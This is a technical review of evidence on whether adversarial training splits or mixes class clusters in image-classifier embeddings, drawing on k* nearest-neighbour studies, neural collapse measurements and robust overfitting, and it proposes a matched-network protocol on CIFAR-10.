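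Rescaling every embedding to length 1 is a practical compromise. The squared Euclidean distance between two embeddings is then $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so Euclidean distance and cosine distance rank neighbours identically. Nguyen and Kornblith found that this rescaling improved their clustering and did not change the overall trends. Repeating the analysis without rescaling shows whether the result depends on embedding length.

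Distances also become nearly equal in many dimensions, an effect called concentration. A little noise can then change which point is nearest (*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs*, 2025). Concentration also produces hubs, points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) explains that points near the overall mean are closer to everything else on average, and that this advantage grows with the number of dimensions. *GICDM* (2026) found hubs in real image embeddings. When it embedded ImageNet pictures in 1,024 dimensions with DINOv2, an image network, the most frequent 1% of points appeared over four times as often as average among the five nearest neighbours of other points, and 10% never appeared. Every other combination of images and embedding that it tested was affected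 more.

A hub can lower k\* values across a class. If one dog is among the five nearest neighbours of half of 80 cats, none of those 40 cats can have a k\* value above 5/80, or about 0.06, however tightly the cats cluster. Two networks with the same architecture can still have hubs of different strengths. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) cites earlier work that attributes hubs to the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary, and adversarial training could change that number.

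To check for hubs, researchers can count how often each embedding appears in other embeddings' neighbour lists and compute the skewness of these counts for both networks. Rescaling the embeddings to length 1 often reduces hubs. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), it reduced the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37 for high-dimensional bell-shaped data. *scikit-hubness* (2019) describes software for measuring and reducing hubs.

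Counts based on link length are less affected by hubs, which *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* describes as occurring in lists of nearest neighbours but not within a fixed radius. They are still affected by the concentration of distances in high dimensions. Suppose a class consists of two round clouds in 64 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and with means 10 apart. With about 80 samples per cloud, links within a cloud are about 9 long, while samples from different clouds are typically only 15 apart. A cut-off of three times the median link would be about 27, so it would count this clearly split class as one piece. The cut-off therefore has to be set using artificial classes with the same number of dimensions.

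### A protocol for matched networks

The following design combines these remedies. It uses CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class and is small enough for many training runs.

1. **Train matched networks.** Use one architecture and one recipe, with attack bounds of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and ten random seeds for each bound. Networks with the same seed start from the same weights and receive the images in the same order. Train a separate set with TRADES if the conclusion is meant to cover it.
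2. **Match accuracy.** Save checkpoints throughout training and measure clean accuracy on images set aside for this purpose. Compare each robust network with the fully trained standard network, with a standard checkpoint within half a percentage point of its accuracy, and with a standard network that reached that accuracy on fewer training images.
3. **Collect the embeddings.** Pass the same unmodified test images through every network, take the penultimate layer and rescale each embedding to length 1.
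4. **Measure spread and overlap.** For spread relative to separation, average the normalized variance $V$ over all pairs that include the class. For overlap, compute the share of foreign labels among each sample's five nearest neighbours.
5. **Count pieces and run the null test.** Build the minimum spanning tree of the class, adding links from shortest to longest. Count a link as a gap if it joins two groups that each hold at least 5% of the class and if it is unusually long. "Unusually long" means that, relative to the median link, it exceeds the longest such link in 95% of the artificial one-piece classes from the null test, rescaled to length 1 in the same way. The number of pieces is the number of gaps plus one.
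6. **Check the count on a known case.** Train a network on merged classes, as Yang and colleagues did, and confirm that the rule finds two pieces in most of them. If it misses them, a finding of no difference between robust and standard networks means little.
7. **Report paired differences.** For every class and seed, subtract the standard network's value from the robust network's. Give the average difference for each class with a 95% interval, and do the same for the average over all classes.

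The intervals should reflect variation between seeds, because the ten classes in one network all come from the same training run. Suppose a class gains one piece in three of five seeds and none in the other two. The average gain is 0.6, but the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 1.28. If the class gains a piece in six of ten seeds, the average is the same and the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.97. (These use the usual t-interval, which is only approximate for whole-number counts.)

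Training with several seeds also shows whether the same pieces form each time. Nguyen and Kornblith found that repeated training runs recovered the narrower categories about equally well but assigned the images to clusters very differently. Two robust networks may both split the dog images in two but put different images in each piece, in which case the training method determines how many pieces form but not which images each one contains.

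### What each pattern of results would mean

Researchers should decide how to interpret the results before seeing them. A measure "rises" if the interval for the average change across classes lies above zero, at least seven of the ten classes increase, and the increase grows with the attack bound. It is "unchanged" if the whole interval lies within chosen limits, such as ±0.2 pieces per class. If the interval is too wide to support either conclusion, researchers should run more seeds.

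| Normalized variance | Foreign neighbours | Pieces | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| any result | unchanged | rises | more pieces |
| any result | rises | unchanged | more overlap, no more pieces |
| rises | unchanged | unchanged | more spread relative to separation only |
| any result | rises | rises | more overlap, and possibly more pieces |
| unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | no detectable change |

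The normalized variance can have any value in the first row because a class can split without becoming more spread out. In the fourth row, the extra pieces may be small groups of misplaced images. To check, researchers can remove every image whose neighbours in either network mostly belong to other classes, then repeat the count and the null test for both networks. If the robust network still has more pieces, its classes are more fragmented as well as more mixed.

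The mean k\* value has no column because both splitting and mixing lower it, though reporting it would allow comparison with published results.

Whether a robust network's classes seem more fragmented also depends on which standard network it is compared with. If the robust network has more pieces than the fully trained standard network and both accuracy-matched ones, lower accuracy is an unlikely explanation. If it has more pieces than only the fully trained network, adversarial training still leaves classes in more pieces in practice, but other ways of losing the same accuracy might do so too. If comparisons with the two accuracy-matched networks give different results, training time or the amount of training data probably matters, and it remains unclear whether adversarial training has an effect of its own.

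## Evidence from nearest neighbours in robust and standard networks

The main evidence that adversarial training fragments classes comes from Kotyan and colleagues, who compared an adversarially trained ImageNet network with a standard one for each of three architectures. They used k\* values, which record how far down an image's list of nearest neighbours the first image of another class comes. The robust network had more "fractured" classes in all three pairs. This is good evidence that neighbourhoods are less pure in these robust networks, but k\* values fall as much when classes mix as when a class splits. The robust networks were also less accurate, which could account for most of the difference for ResNet-50 but probably not for ViT-B.

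### Three pairs of ImageNet networks

The table gives results for the 50,000 unmodified validation images, 50 from each of the 1,000 classes.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | "Fractured" | "Overlapped" | "Clustered" | Mean k\* | Average skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.15% | 935 | 56 | 9 | 0.12 | 4.22 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 65.28% | 975 | 20 | 5 | 0.07 | 5.62 |
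| WideResNet-50 | standard | 81.41% | 650 | 135 | 215 | 0.26 | 2.13 |
| WideResNet-50 | adversarial | 69.22% | 895 | 66 | 39 | 0.11 | 4.53 |
| ViT-B | standard | 75.53% | 652 | 149 | 199 | 0.26 | 2.15 |
| ViT-B | adversarial | 72.88% | 823 | 83 | 94 | 0.15 | 3.98 |

With 50 images per class, a mean k\* value of 0.12 corresponds to an average rank of about 6 for the first neighbour from another class. In the robust ResNet-50, the average rank is between 3 and 4. It drops from 13 to between 5 and 6 in WideResNet-50, a wider version of ResNet-50, and from 13 to between 7 and 8 in ViT-B.

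The count of "fractured" classes understates the ResNet-50 result. The count rises by 40 in ResNet-50, compared with 245 in WideResNet-50 and 171 in ViT-B, but the standard ResNet-50 had only 65 classes that weren't already "fractured". Mean k\* falls by about 42% in ResNet-50 and ViT-B and by 58% in WideResNet-50. The published skewness values may not follow the printed formula exactly, as some exceed its maximum. But both networks in a pair have the same class sizes and were presumably analysed with the same code, so the comparison within a pair should still be fair.

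These numbers do not measure how many pieces a class has split into. If a class were split into pieces containing only its own images, a mean k\* of 0.07 would correspond to about 14 pieces of three or four images each. But many of the low values are more likely due to mixing between classes, since the robust ResNet-50 misclassified over a third of the images. Kotyan and colleagues also plotted the ranked neighbours of individual images for the robust networks, but did not use these plots to count pieces.

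### Cars and other exceptions

Kotyan and colleagues also tested the networks on 16 broad categories with 80 images each. The table shows how three of these categories differ between the standard network (left of each arrow) and the robust one (right).

| Category | Measure | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | mean k\* | 0.57 → 0.40 | 0.87 → 0.64 | 0.91 → 0.76 |
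| Airplane | skewness | −0.84 → −0.40 | −3.75 → −1.51 | −3.27 → −3.26 |
| Bicycle | mean k\* | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.21 → 0.16 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
| Bicycle | skewness | 2.60 → 3.56 | 1.30 → 2.76 | 0.25 → 0.84 |
| Car | mean k\* | 0.45 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.62 |
| Car | skewness | −0.17 → 0.18 | −0.57 → −0.81 | −0.75 → −1.26 |

Cars are the exception, because in ViT-B they become more "clustered" after adversarial training. Their mean k\* also rises, so their neighbourhoods are purer. The evidence from WideResNet-50 is weaker. The skewness of cars also moves towards "clustered", but only by 0.24, which chance could easily produce with only 80 images. Their mean k\* stays the same, and its standard deviation rises from 0.20 to 0.27. Skewness also does not reflect every change in k\*. For airplanes in ViT-B, it barely moves while mean k\* falls from 0.91 to 0.76.

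In ResNet-50, the mean also falls for dogs (0.14 to 0.06), elephants (0.62 to 0.33) and trucks (0.44 to 0.24). The overall decline is clear, though it doesn't hold for every category in every network.

These broad categories are a poor test of whether adversarial training splits a class, because the networks were not trained on them. Training on the 1,000 finer ImageNet classes pushes dog breeds apart, so dogs could form many separate clusters even in a network that classifies every image correctly. The results for the 1,000 classes avoid this problem.

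### The layer and the source of the robust networks

The comparison almost certainly uses the logit layer. In it, the standard ResNet-50 has 935 "fractured", 56 "overlapped" and 9 "clustered" classes, the same counts that Kotyan and colleagues report elsewhere for the logit layer. In the penultimate layer, the same network has 837, 157 and 6. The captions for the plots of the robust networks also name the logit layer. The comparison therefore leaves open whether adversarial training has the same effect on the penultimate layer.

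The source of the robust networks is less certain. Kotyan and colleagues credit them to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which compared attacks and defences. That benchmark appeared before the vision transformer did, so it can't be the source of a robust ViT-B. A later benchmark from the same group, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), is a better candidate because it includes robust and standard versions of all three architectures. Its clean accuracies are also close to those in the k\* study:

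| Network | Training | Accuracy in the k\* study | Accuracy in the 2023 benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.15% | 75.9% |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 65.28% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-50 | standard | 81.41% | 81.5% |
| WideResNet-50 | adversarial | 69.22% | 70.1% |
| ViT-B | standard | 75.53% | 75.8% |
| ViT-B | adversarial | 72.88% | 73.4% |

The match for the standard ViT-B is the most informative, because this architecture's accuracy varies a lot with training. The benchmark's other standard ViT-B, which was first trained on a larger dataset, reached 84.6%. For the robust ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, accuracy doesn't identify the match, because the benchmark also tested networks of both types from another group, and their accuracies of 64.2% and 68.8% are about as close.

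If the networks came from the 2023 benchmark, the robust ones were trained against perturbations bounded by 4/255, with three PGD steps per image. The pairs may also differ in more than adversarial training, because the benchmark's team trained its own robust networks but collected most of the standard ones ready-made. Its recipe for the robust ViT-B included random image distortions, blends of two images with blended labels, label smoothing, and averaging of the weights over time. Label smoothing tends to tighten class clusters, so it is unlikely to explain lower k\* values, but the effect of the whole recipe is hard to predict.

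### Does fracturing explain the loss of accuracy?

Kotyan and colleagues go further than reporting a difference. They argue that fracturing explains why robust networks are less accurate on clean images. The argument has three premises:

1. Adversarially trained networks have more "fractured" classes than standard ones.
2. More accurate networks have higher k\* values and lower skewness.
3. A network that has to gather varied images into one cluster, because they share a label, often does so at the expense of robust features.

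On this view, a standard network can form tidy clusters partly by using features that an attacker can easily change. A robust network cannot rely on those features, so its clusters break up and its accuracy falls.

The three pairs support the claim that robust networks have more "fractured" classes, at least on average. Each pair contains only one network per training method, so we can't tell how much the counts vary between training runs. Still, chance differences between runs are unlikely to have produced shifts of 171 and 245 classes in the same direction.

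The link between accuracy and k\* is too weak to support the argument. Across the six standard networks in the study, including ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B0 and a second ViT, the correlation between accuracy and average skewness is −0.56, which is weak evidence of a link with so few networks. The standard ViT-B is slightly less accurate than the standard ResNet-50, but its average skewness is half as high.

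The link breaks down completely under attack. Kotyan and colleagues attacked both ResNet-50s with PGD and measured the k\* values of the perturbed images:

| Attack bound | Standard: accuracy | Standard: mean k\* | Standard: skewness | Robust: accuracy | Robust: mean k\* | Robust: skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.15% | 0.12 | 4.22 | 65.28% | 0.07 | 5.62 |
| 2/255 | 0.00% | 0.06 | 5.70 | 51.29% | 0.05 | 6.03 |
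| 4/255 | 0.00% | 0.05 | 5.85 | 36.68% | 0.04 | 6.31 |
| 8/255 | 0.03% | 0.04 | 6.36 | 16.69% | 0.03 | 6.62 |

At 2/255, the standard network misclassifies every image and the robust one classifies half of them correctly, yet the standard network has a slightly higher mean k\* and lower skewness. This is possible because k\* depends on true labels, so images that an attack moves together into a wrong region can still have neighbours of their own class. At 8/255, cars have a skewness of −0.30 in the standard network ("overlapped") and 4.97 in the robust one ("fractured"). The order reverses for airplanes, which have a skewness of 6.94 in the standard network and 0.34 in the robust one.

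Kotyan and colleagues interpret the rise in skewness with attack strength as further evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But between clean images and an attack bound of 4/255, average skewness increases by 0.69 in the robust network, compared with 1.63 in the standard network. The robust network's neighbourhoods are less pure on clean images, and an attack changes them less.

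The study does not directly test the claim about robust features, since it measures neither how varied the images of a class are nor which features a network uses. If the claim were right, the most varied classes should lose the most purity. Dogs do have the largest relative fall in mean k\* in ResNet-50, at 57%. However, the mean also falls by nearly half for elephants and trucks, and dogs had no common training label that could have forced the network to group them together.

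Even if all three premises were true, they would not show that fracturing causes the loss of accuracy. Predictions and k\* values come from the same logits, and misclassified images tend to lie among images of another class. The loss of accuracy could therefore equally be the cause of the lower k\* values.

Larger increases in skewness also don't consistently come with larger drops in accuracy. Average skewness rises by 1.40 in ResNet-50, 1.83 in ViT-B and 2.40 in WideResNet-50, while accuracy falls by 10.9, 2.7 and 12.2 percentage points respectively. If fracturing were the main cause of lower accuracy, ViT-B should have lost more accuracy than ResNet-50.

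The accuracy of ViT-B within each label also suggests that a class can become "fractured" without becoming much less accurate:

| Label | Accuracy, standard ViT-B | Accuracy, robust ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| "Fractured" | 68.12% | 68.87% |
| "Overlapped" | 84.97% | 88.29% |
| "Clustered" | 92.73% | 94.45% |
| All classes | 75.53% | 72.88% |

The robust network is more accurate than the standard one within every label, although it is less accurate overall. This can happen if fairly accurate classes move from "overlapped" to "fractured", which raises the average accuracy of both groups. The claim that fracturing explains the loss of accuracy is also hard to reconcile with Kotyan and colleagues' own warning that accuracy can be high even when a class is fractured.

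### ResNet-50 at equal accuracy

The study contains no standard ResNet-50 that reaches 65% accuracy on clean images. But it includes results for the standard network on damaged images and for ResNet-50s trained on other data, some of which come close to that accuracy.

| Network | Test images | Accuracy | "Fractured" | Mean k\* | Average skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | clean | 76.15% | 935 | 0.12 | 4.22 |
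| Trained on ordinary and stylized images | clean | 74.59% | 939 | 0.11 | 4.38 |
| Standard | cropped to 220 pixels | 67.77% | 985 | 0.08 | 5.05 |
| Standard | with random noise of strength 0.12 | 65.76% | 984 | 0.08 | 5.19 |
| **Adversarially trained** | **clean** | **65.28%** | **975** | **0.07** | **5.62** |
| Standard | cropped to 180 pixels | 62.52% | 992 | 0.06 | 5.48 |
| Trained on stylized images only | clean | 60.18% | 994 | 0.06 | 5.80 |

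The row with noise is the closest match to the robust network. Noise lowers the standard network's accuracy to almost the same level as adversarial training does, and raises average skewness from 4.22 to 5.19, about 70% of the rise to 5.62 in the robust network. The standard network has 984 "fractured" classes on noisy images, against 975 for the robust network, but so small a difference could be due to chance.

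The remaining skewness gap of 0.43 between the robust network and the noisy images isn't clear evidence of an effect of adversarial training, because different kinds of damage give different skewness at the same accuracy. The standard network is about 54% accurate both on images cropped to 140 pixels and on images rotated clockwise by 30 degrees. Average skewness is 6.03 for the cropped images and 5.39 for the rotated ones, a larger gap of 0.64.

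An important weakness of the comparison is that noise changes the images, while adversarial training changes the network. Noise moves each embedding differently and may mix classes that the network would keep apart on clean images. So the result shows that an ordinary loss of accuracy can produce most of the difference, but not that it did so in the robust network.

The networks trained on stylized images avoid this weakness because they differ in training and can be compared on clean images. Linear interpolation between the network trained on both clean and stylized images and the one trained only on stylized images gives about 975 "fractured" classes and a skewness of 5.3 at the robust network's accuracy of 65.28%. The robust network has 975 fractured classes and a skewness of 5.62. At equal accuracy, adversarial training therefore seems to produce about as many fractured classes as another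 change in training would, and modestly higher skewness. This estimate is rough because it assumes a straight line between two networks almost 15 points apart in accuracy.

Training on stylized images may also be too similar to adversarial training to be a neutral comparison. A network trained on stylized images has to rely more on shape because the original texture is gone. According to *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, adversarially trained networks also rely more on shape. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of its ResNet-50 on stylized images from 7.4% to 13.2%, although accuracy on ordinary images fell. If relying less on texture makes neighbourhoods less pure, comparing the two networks would hide part of the effect of adversarial training.

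### ViT-B, where accuracy hardly changes

The ViT-B results are the hardest to explain if k\* merely follows accuracy. The model's accuracy falls by 2.65 points, but its average skewness rises from 2.15 to 3.98 and its mean k\* drops from 0.26 to 0.15.

Lower accuracy is unlikely to be the main reason for the robust ViT-B's higher skewness. Another standard ViT-B in the k\* study is 81.07% accurate and has an average skewness of 1.86. The standard ViT-B in the robust comparison is 5.54 points less accurate, but its skewness is only 0.29 higher. At that rate, the robust model's 2.65-point loss in accuracy would raise skewness by about 0.14. The rate for noisy images in ResNet-50 would give a rise of about 0.25, but the actual rise is 1.83.

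But this doesn't isolate adversarial training as the cause. The standard ViT-B was weak for its architecture, since the pretrained version reached 84.6%. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* found that ViT was the only architecture whose average performance over ten test sets, most of them with unusual or damaged images, improved with adversarial training. ViT-B's average score rose from 35.8 to 39.1, while ResNet-50's fell from 34.1 to 30.2. The study suggests that the attacked images acted as extra training data and made up for the transformer's weak built-in assumptions about images.

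The small drop in clean accuracy may therefore be a larger drop partly offset by a gain from better training. Two networks with almost the same accuracy can still differ in several ways, including their training recipes. A standard ViT-B trained with the same recipe as the robust one would be a much better comparison.

Even if adversarial training caused the whole change in ViT-B, the k\* values would not show whether the classes split or mixed. The robust ViT-B still misclassified 27% of the images, so considerable mixing is possible. The share of each image's nearest few neighbours that have a different label would help to distinguish mixing from splitting.

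The WideResNet-50 results provide little evidence for either side. The network's accuracy falls by 12.2 points, which might explain a large part of the change, but the study has no other results for this architecture to compare it with. The robust WideResNet-50 also has fewer "fractured" classes than a standard ResNet-50 tested on noisy images at similar accuracy: 895 at 69.22% accuracy, compared with 972 at 70.47% for the ResNet-50 at a noise strength of 0.08. However, this comparison reflects the difference between the two architectures more than the effect of adversarial training.

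### The 2024 comparison of robust networks

The 2024 follow-up to the k\* study appears to support the opposite conclusion. Among the many robust networks it examined, those with higher clean and robust accuracy were less "fractured".

The networks came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that launched with over 120 networks (*RobustBench*, 2020). RobustBench scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, because weaker tests had often made defences look better than they were. The leaderboard covers attacks that limit the change to each pixel ($L_\infty$) or to the whole image ($L_2$), as well as common corruptions such as noise or blur.

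The follow-up's main table gives these averages for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes:

| Type of robustness | "Fractured" classes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Common corruptions | 4.05 |
| $L_2$ | 5.63 |
| $L_\infty$ | 8.55 |

The follow-up's text and table order the networks differently. The table is more likely to be right, because the follow-up also reports a positive average skewness for all $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ networks but only for most corruption-robust ones. This fits with corruption-robust networks being the least "fractured". We would also expect the table's order if clean accuracy mattered most, since resistance to common corruptions usually reduces clean accuracy less than resistance to $L_\infty$ attacks does.

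The table has no row for standard training, and combining the two studies doesn't fill this gap. The follow-up's $L_\infty$ networks have on average 760 "fractured" ImageNet classes, fewer than the 935 of the standard ResNet-50 in the 2023 study. But the architectures differ, and the skewness values seem to be on different scales. In the 2023 study, a ViT-B with 652 "fractured" classes has an average skewness of 2.15, while the follow-up's $L_\infty$ networks have more of them but an average skewness of only 1.21. The two studies probably use different layers or calculate skewness differently.

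### How both findings can be true

The 2023 study compares robust networks with standard ones, while the follow-up compares robust networks with each other. Both patterns appear in the 2023 data. Robust accuracy in this table means accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The values come from the 2023 benchmark, which is probably also the source of the networks.

| Architecture | Robust accuracy of the robust network | Clean accuracy of the robust network | "Fractured", robust network | "Fractured", standard network |
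|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.1% | 65.28% | 975 | 935 |
| WideResNet-50 | 39.3% | 69.22% | 895 | 650 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 72.88% | 823 | 652 |

From the top row to the bottom, the robust networks become more robust and less "fractured", as in the follow-up. But in every row, the robust network is more "fractured" than the standard one. The comparison across rows also mixes architectures. The robust ViT-B has fewer "fractured" classes than the standard ResNet-50, so comparing those two could suggest that adversarial training makes classes less "fractured".

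Differences in clean accuracy may explain much of both patterns. A robust network is usually less accurate on clean images than a standard network with the same architecture. Among robust networks, however, clean and robust accuracy tend to rise together. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* tested 19 adversarially trained networks against several attacks, and the correlation between their clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy is 0.94. If networks with higher clean accuracy also have purer neighbourhoods, robust networks will have less pure neighbourhoods than standard ones, and the most robust networks will have the purest neighbourhoods among the robust ones. The ViT-B results suggest that clean accuracy is not the whole explanation.

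Larger networks and better training recipes can raise both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. In the same benchmark, the robust ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 have clean accuracies of 67.0%, 71.0% and 72.4% on a sample of 1,000 images, and 34.1%, 42.2% and 46.7% under AutoAttack. For Swin-S, another transformer, a better recipe raised clean accuracy from 73.9% to 76.6% and AutoAttack accuracy from 48.7% to 55.6% with no change in architecture. The follow-up's trend could therefore reflect size and recipe, so it doesn't establish that robustness itself makes class clusters tidier.

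Training a series of matched networks with increasing attack bounds would separate the effects of robustness and clean accuracy, because robust accuracy usually rises with the bound while clean accuracy falls. If neighbourhoods became purer even as clean accuracy fell, robustness would be the better explanation. If they became less pure, the 2023 finding would hold within a single controlled series. Neither k\* study trained such a series, since both used existing networks.

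Both sets of results date from 2024 or earlier, and more recent work on the geometry of robust networks has not repeated the comparison. The 2026 study of decision boundaries in pixel space and Ismalej and colleagues' 2026 study of small MNIST networks address related questions, but neither tests whether the k\* difference between robust and standard ImageNet networks recurs in newly trained pairs.

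## Evidence from within-class variance and neural collapse

Measurements of within-class variance seem to contradict the k\* results, but only on training images. In 2023, Su and colleagues found that if adversarial training runs long enough, the training images of each class shrink almost to a single point, which leaves little room for separate pieces. On test images, the classes are more spread out than after standard training, and an image's neighbours belong to its own class less often. This suggests that adversarial training mixes classes, though it may also split them.

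### How classes collapse late in training

Neural collapse develops mainly in what Kothapalli calls the terminal phase of training, when the network already classifies every training image correctly but the loss keeps falling. During this phase, all four quantities, NC1 to NC4, move towards zero.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) explains this with a simplified model in which each training image's embedding is a list of numbers that training can adjust freely, whatever the image looks like. With cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large values, the collapsed arrangement is the only global minimum, and there are no other local minima where training could get stuck. A class shrinks in this model because two images with the same label contribute to the loss in the same way, so they have the same best position.

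The model does not cover test images, because they don't appear in the loss. As *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* points out, infinitely many networks can collapse on the same training images and still behave very differently on new ones. The model also leaves out the pixels, so it cannot represent a small change to an image. Su and colleagues therefore doubt that it can explain collapse under adversarial training, and the evidence on that has to come from experiments.

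### Collapse on training images

Su and colleagues trained VGG11 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, running each setting three times for 400 epochs (passes through the training data). Adversarial training used a bound of 8/255 and ten PGD steps. They reached the same conclusions with attacks that limit the total change to the image, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Because they trained each architecture both normally and adversarially, their comparison is much better controlled than the one between ready-made ImageNet networks in the k\* study.

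Their NC1 omits the division by the number of classes, so on CIFAR-10 it is ten times the value from the formula given earlier. This doesn't affect comparisons between training methods on the same dataset. They present the results as curves rather than tables, so the comparisons here are approximate.

After standard training, the features of clean training images collapsed as expected. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely changed this, but images altered by a PGD attack bounded by 8/255 showed no collapse on any of the measures when grouped by their true labels.

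When Su and colleagues regrouped the attacked images by predicted label, the mean of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean mean of the predicted class. In another test, they attacked every image to make the network mistake it for the next class in the list, and every attack succeeded. The displaced class means were again at equal angles, but their lengths differed and the images stayed loosely scattered around them. An attack on a standard network therefore moves an image of a cat close to the mean of another class, not into empty space between the classes.

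*Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also found that attacks increase distances within classes and reduce distances between them. A class that forms a single cluster on clean images could therefore form several on attacked images, each near the mean of a different class.

The adversarially trained networks classified all training images correctly, both clean and attacked, and both sets collapsed. The attacked images were more scattered than the clean ones, and within-class variance was higher than after standard training. Su and colleagues also measured the angle between the clean and attacked means of each class. It grew early in training, when clean clusters had started to form and attacks could pull images away from them. It then shrank towards zero, so the two means of each class ended up pointing in nearly the same direction.

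They repeated the training on CIFAR-10 with bounds of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255, and tested each network on images attacked at 8/255. The larger the training bound, the more the attacked images collapsed. The k\* studies lack a series of matched networks like this one, but these results are for attacked images, so they do not show how the bound affects clean ones.

These results are evidence against coarse fragmentation of the training images, because large pieces of a class must be close together when the normalized variance $V$ is tiny. But a small NC1 doesn't guarantee a small $V$, and the merged classes in Yang and colleagues' experiments still had subclusters even when almost fully collapsed.

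Su and colleagues also tracked the collapse across layers. NC1 falls steadily towards the end of both kinds of network, but more slowly after adversarial training, so the size of the difference between them depends on the layer.

In the early layers of a standard network, attacked images were about as collapsed as clean ones. Assigning each attacked image to the nearest class mean in these layers classified roughly 40% of them correctly, even though the full network misclassified them all. Most of the displacement caused by the attack therefore builds up in the later layers.

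### TRADES networks are robust without collapse

Su and colleagues also trained the same architectures with TRADES, using a penalty weight of 6, and both terms of the loss went towards zero. But within-class variability remained about ten times as large as under Mądry's method, on both clean and attacked training images, and the class means never became equally spaced. The same happened on CIFAR-100. The TRADES networks fitted the training data equally well, so poor fit can't explain the difference.

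So a network can be robust without collapsing, and results from Mądry's method don't necessarily carry over to TRADES. The weaker collapse also allows separate pieces of a class to be farther apart. If $V$ were 0.001 under Mądry's method, two equal pieces of a class could be at most 0.06 times as far apart as the class means. With $V$ ten times larger, the limit would be 0.2, though a higher limit does not mean that the classes have split.

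### Test images do not collapse

Collapse on training images is a poor guide to collapse on test images, even without adversarial training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes two forms of collapse on test images. The weak form requires every test image to land exactly on one of the class means, and the strong form also requires it to be the mean of the correct class.

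The strong form is unrealistic because the paper's definition requires it to hold for a training set of any size, so a network trained on ten images would have to classify new images as well as any classifier could. The weak form is possible in principle, but it did not occur in the paper's experiments. A ResNet-18 collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. More training data brought the test images closer to collapse but made the training images collapse less.

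A network also does not need neural collapse to work well on new images. Hui and colleagues point out that networks trained for less than one pass through a very large dataset can match the performance of networks that fit their training data perfectly. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) added a penalty that suppresses collapse to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the paper's measure of generalization followed almost the same course as in an ordinary network.

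Su and colleagues confirmed that standard networks don't show neural collapse on test images and found that robust networks are even further from it. On attacked test images, the robust networks' accuracy was below 40%, and their embeddings no longer formed the equally spaced arrangement.

Part of this difference follows from accuracy alone. For example, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, trained the same ResNet-18 in several ways on CIFAR-10. It classified 92.87% of clean test images correctly after standard training and 83.77% after adversarial training. Suppose that both networks showed weak collapse, with every test image exactly on one of ten equally spaced means and the errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones. For an error rate $e$ and $C$ classes, the normalized variance would be

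$$V = \frac{1-(1-e)^2-\dfrac{e^2}{C-1}}{2\left(1-e-\dfrac{e}{C-1}\right)^2}.$$

This gives 0.08 for the standard network and 0.22 for the robust one. The robust network's lower accuracy alone would nearly triple $V$, even though neither network places any image loosely. Testing whether adversarial training loosens the classes beyond this would require comparing networks of equal accuracy, which Su and colleagues did not do.

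The same example shows how much the number of pieces can depend on the counting rule. Each class would have one large group at its own mean and nine small groups at the other classes' means. Counting every group would give ten pieces per class in both networks. Ignoring groups with less than 5% of the class would leave one piece per class in both, because each small group holds less than 2%.

### Robust overfitting

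Adversarially trained networks can show neural collapse on training images but still have scattered features on test images, because they overfit. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that when adversarial training continues past a certain point, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while the error on attacked test images rises, which they call robust overfitting. With standard training, it is usually safe to train for as long as possible.

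The table gives the error on attacked test images at its lowest point and at the end of training. The first four rows use Mądry's method.

| Dataset and bound | Lowest error | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

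On CIFAR-10, the lowest error came shortly after epoch 100, when the training schedule first lowered the learning rate. Su and colleagues reused this attack code and lowered the learning rate at the same epochs, but trained for 400 epochs to reach the terminal phase. Their networks therefore spent most of their training in the period when robust overfitting occurs. During this period, the training images of a class can draw closer together while the network gets worse at classifying new attacked images.

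Robust overfitting mainly explains the results for attacked test images. For clean test images, the ordinary gap between training and test accuracy matters more. The adversarially trained networks of Su and colleagues classified every clean training image correctly, but a ResNet-18 trained by the same method typically classifies about 84% of clean test images correctly. The other 16% can lie among other classes even if the training images cluster neatly by class.

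Collapse and robustness also don't change together. Su and colleagues found that late in training with Mądry's method, accuracy on attacked test images recovered somewhat while the class means became less equally spaced. TRADES networks also overfit, even though they never collapse, which would be hard to explain if collapse itself made a network robust or fragile.

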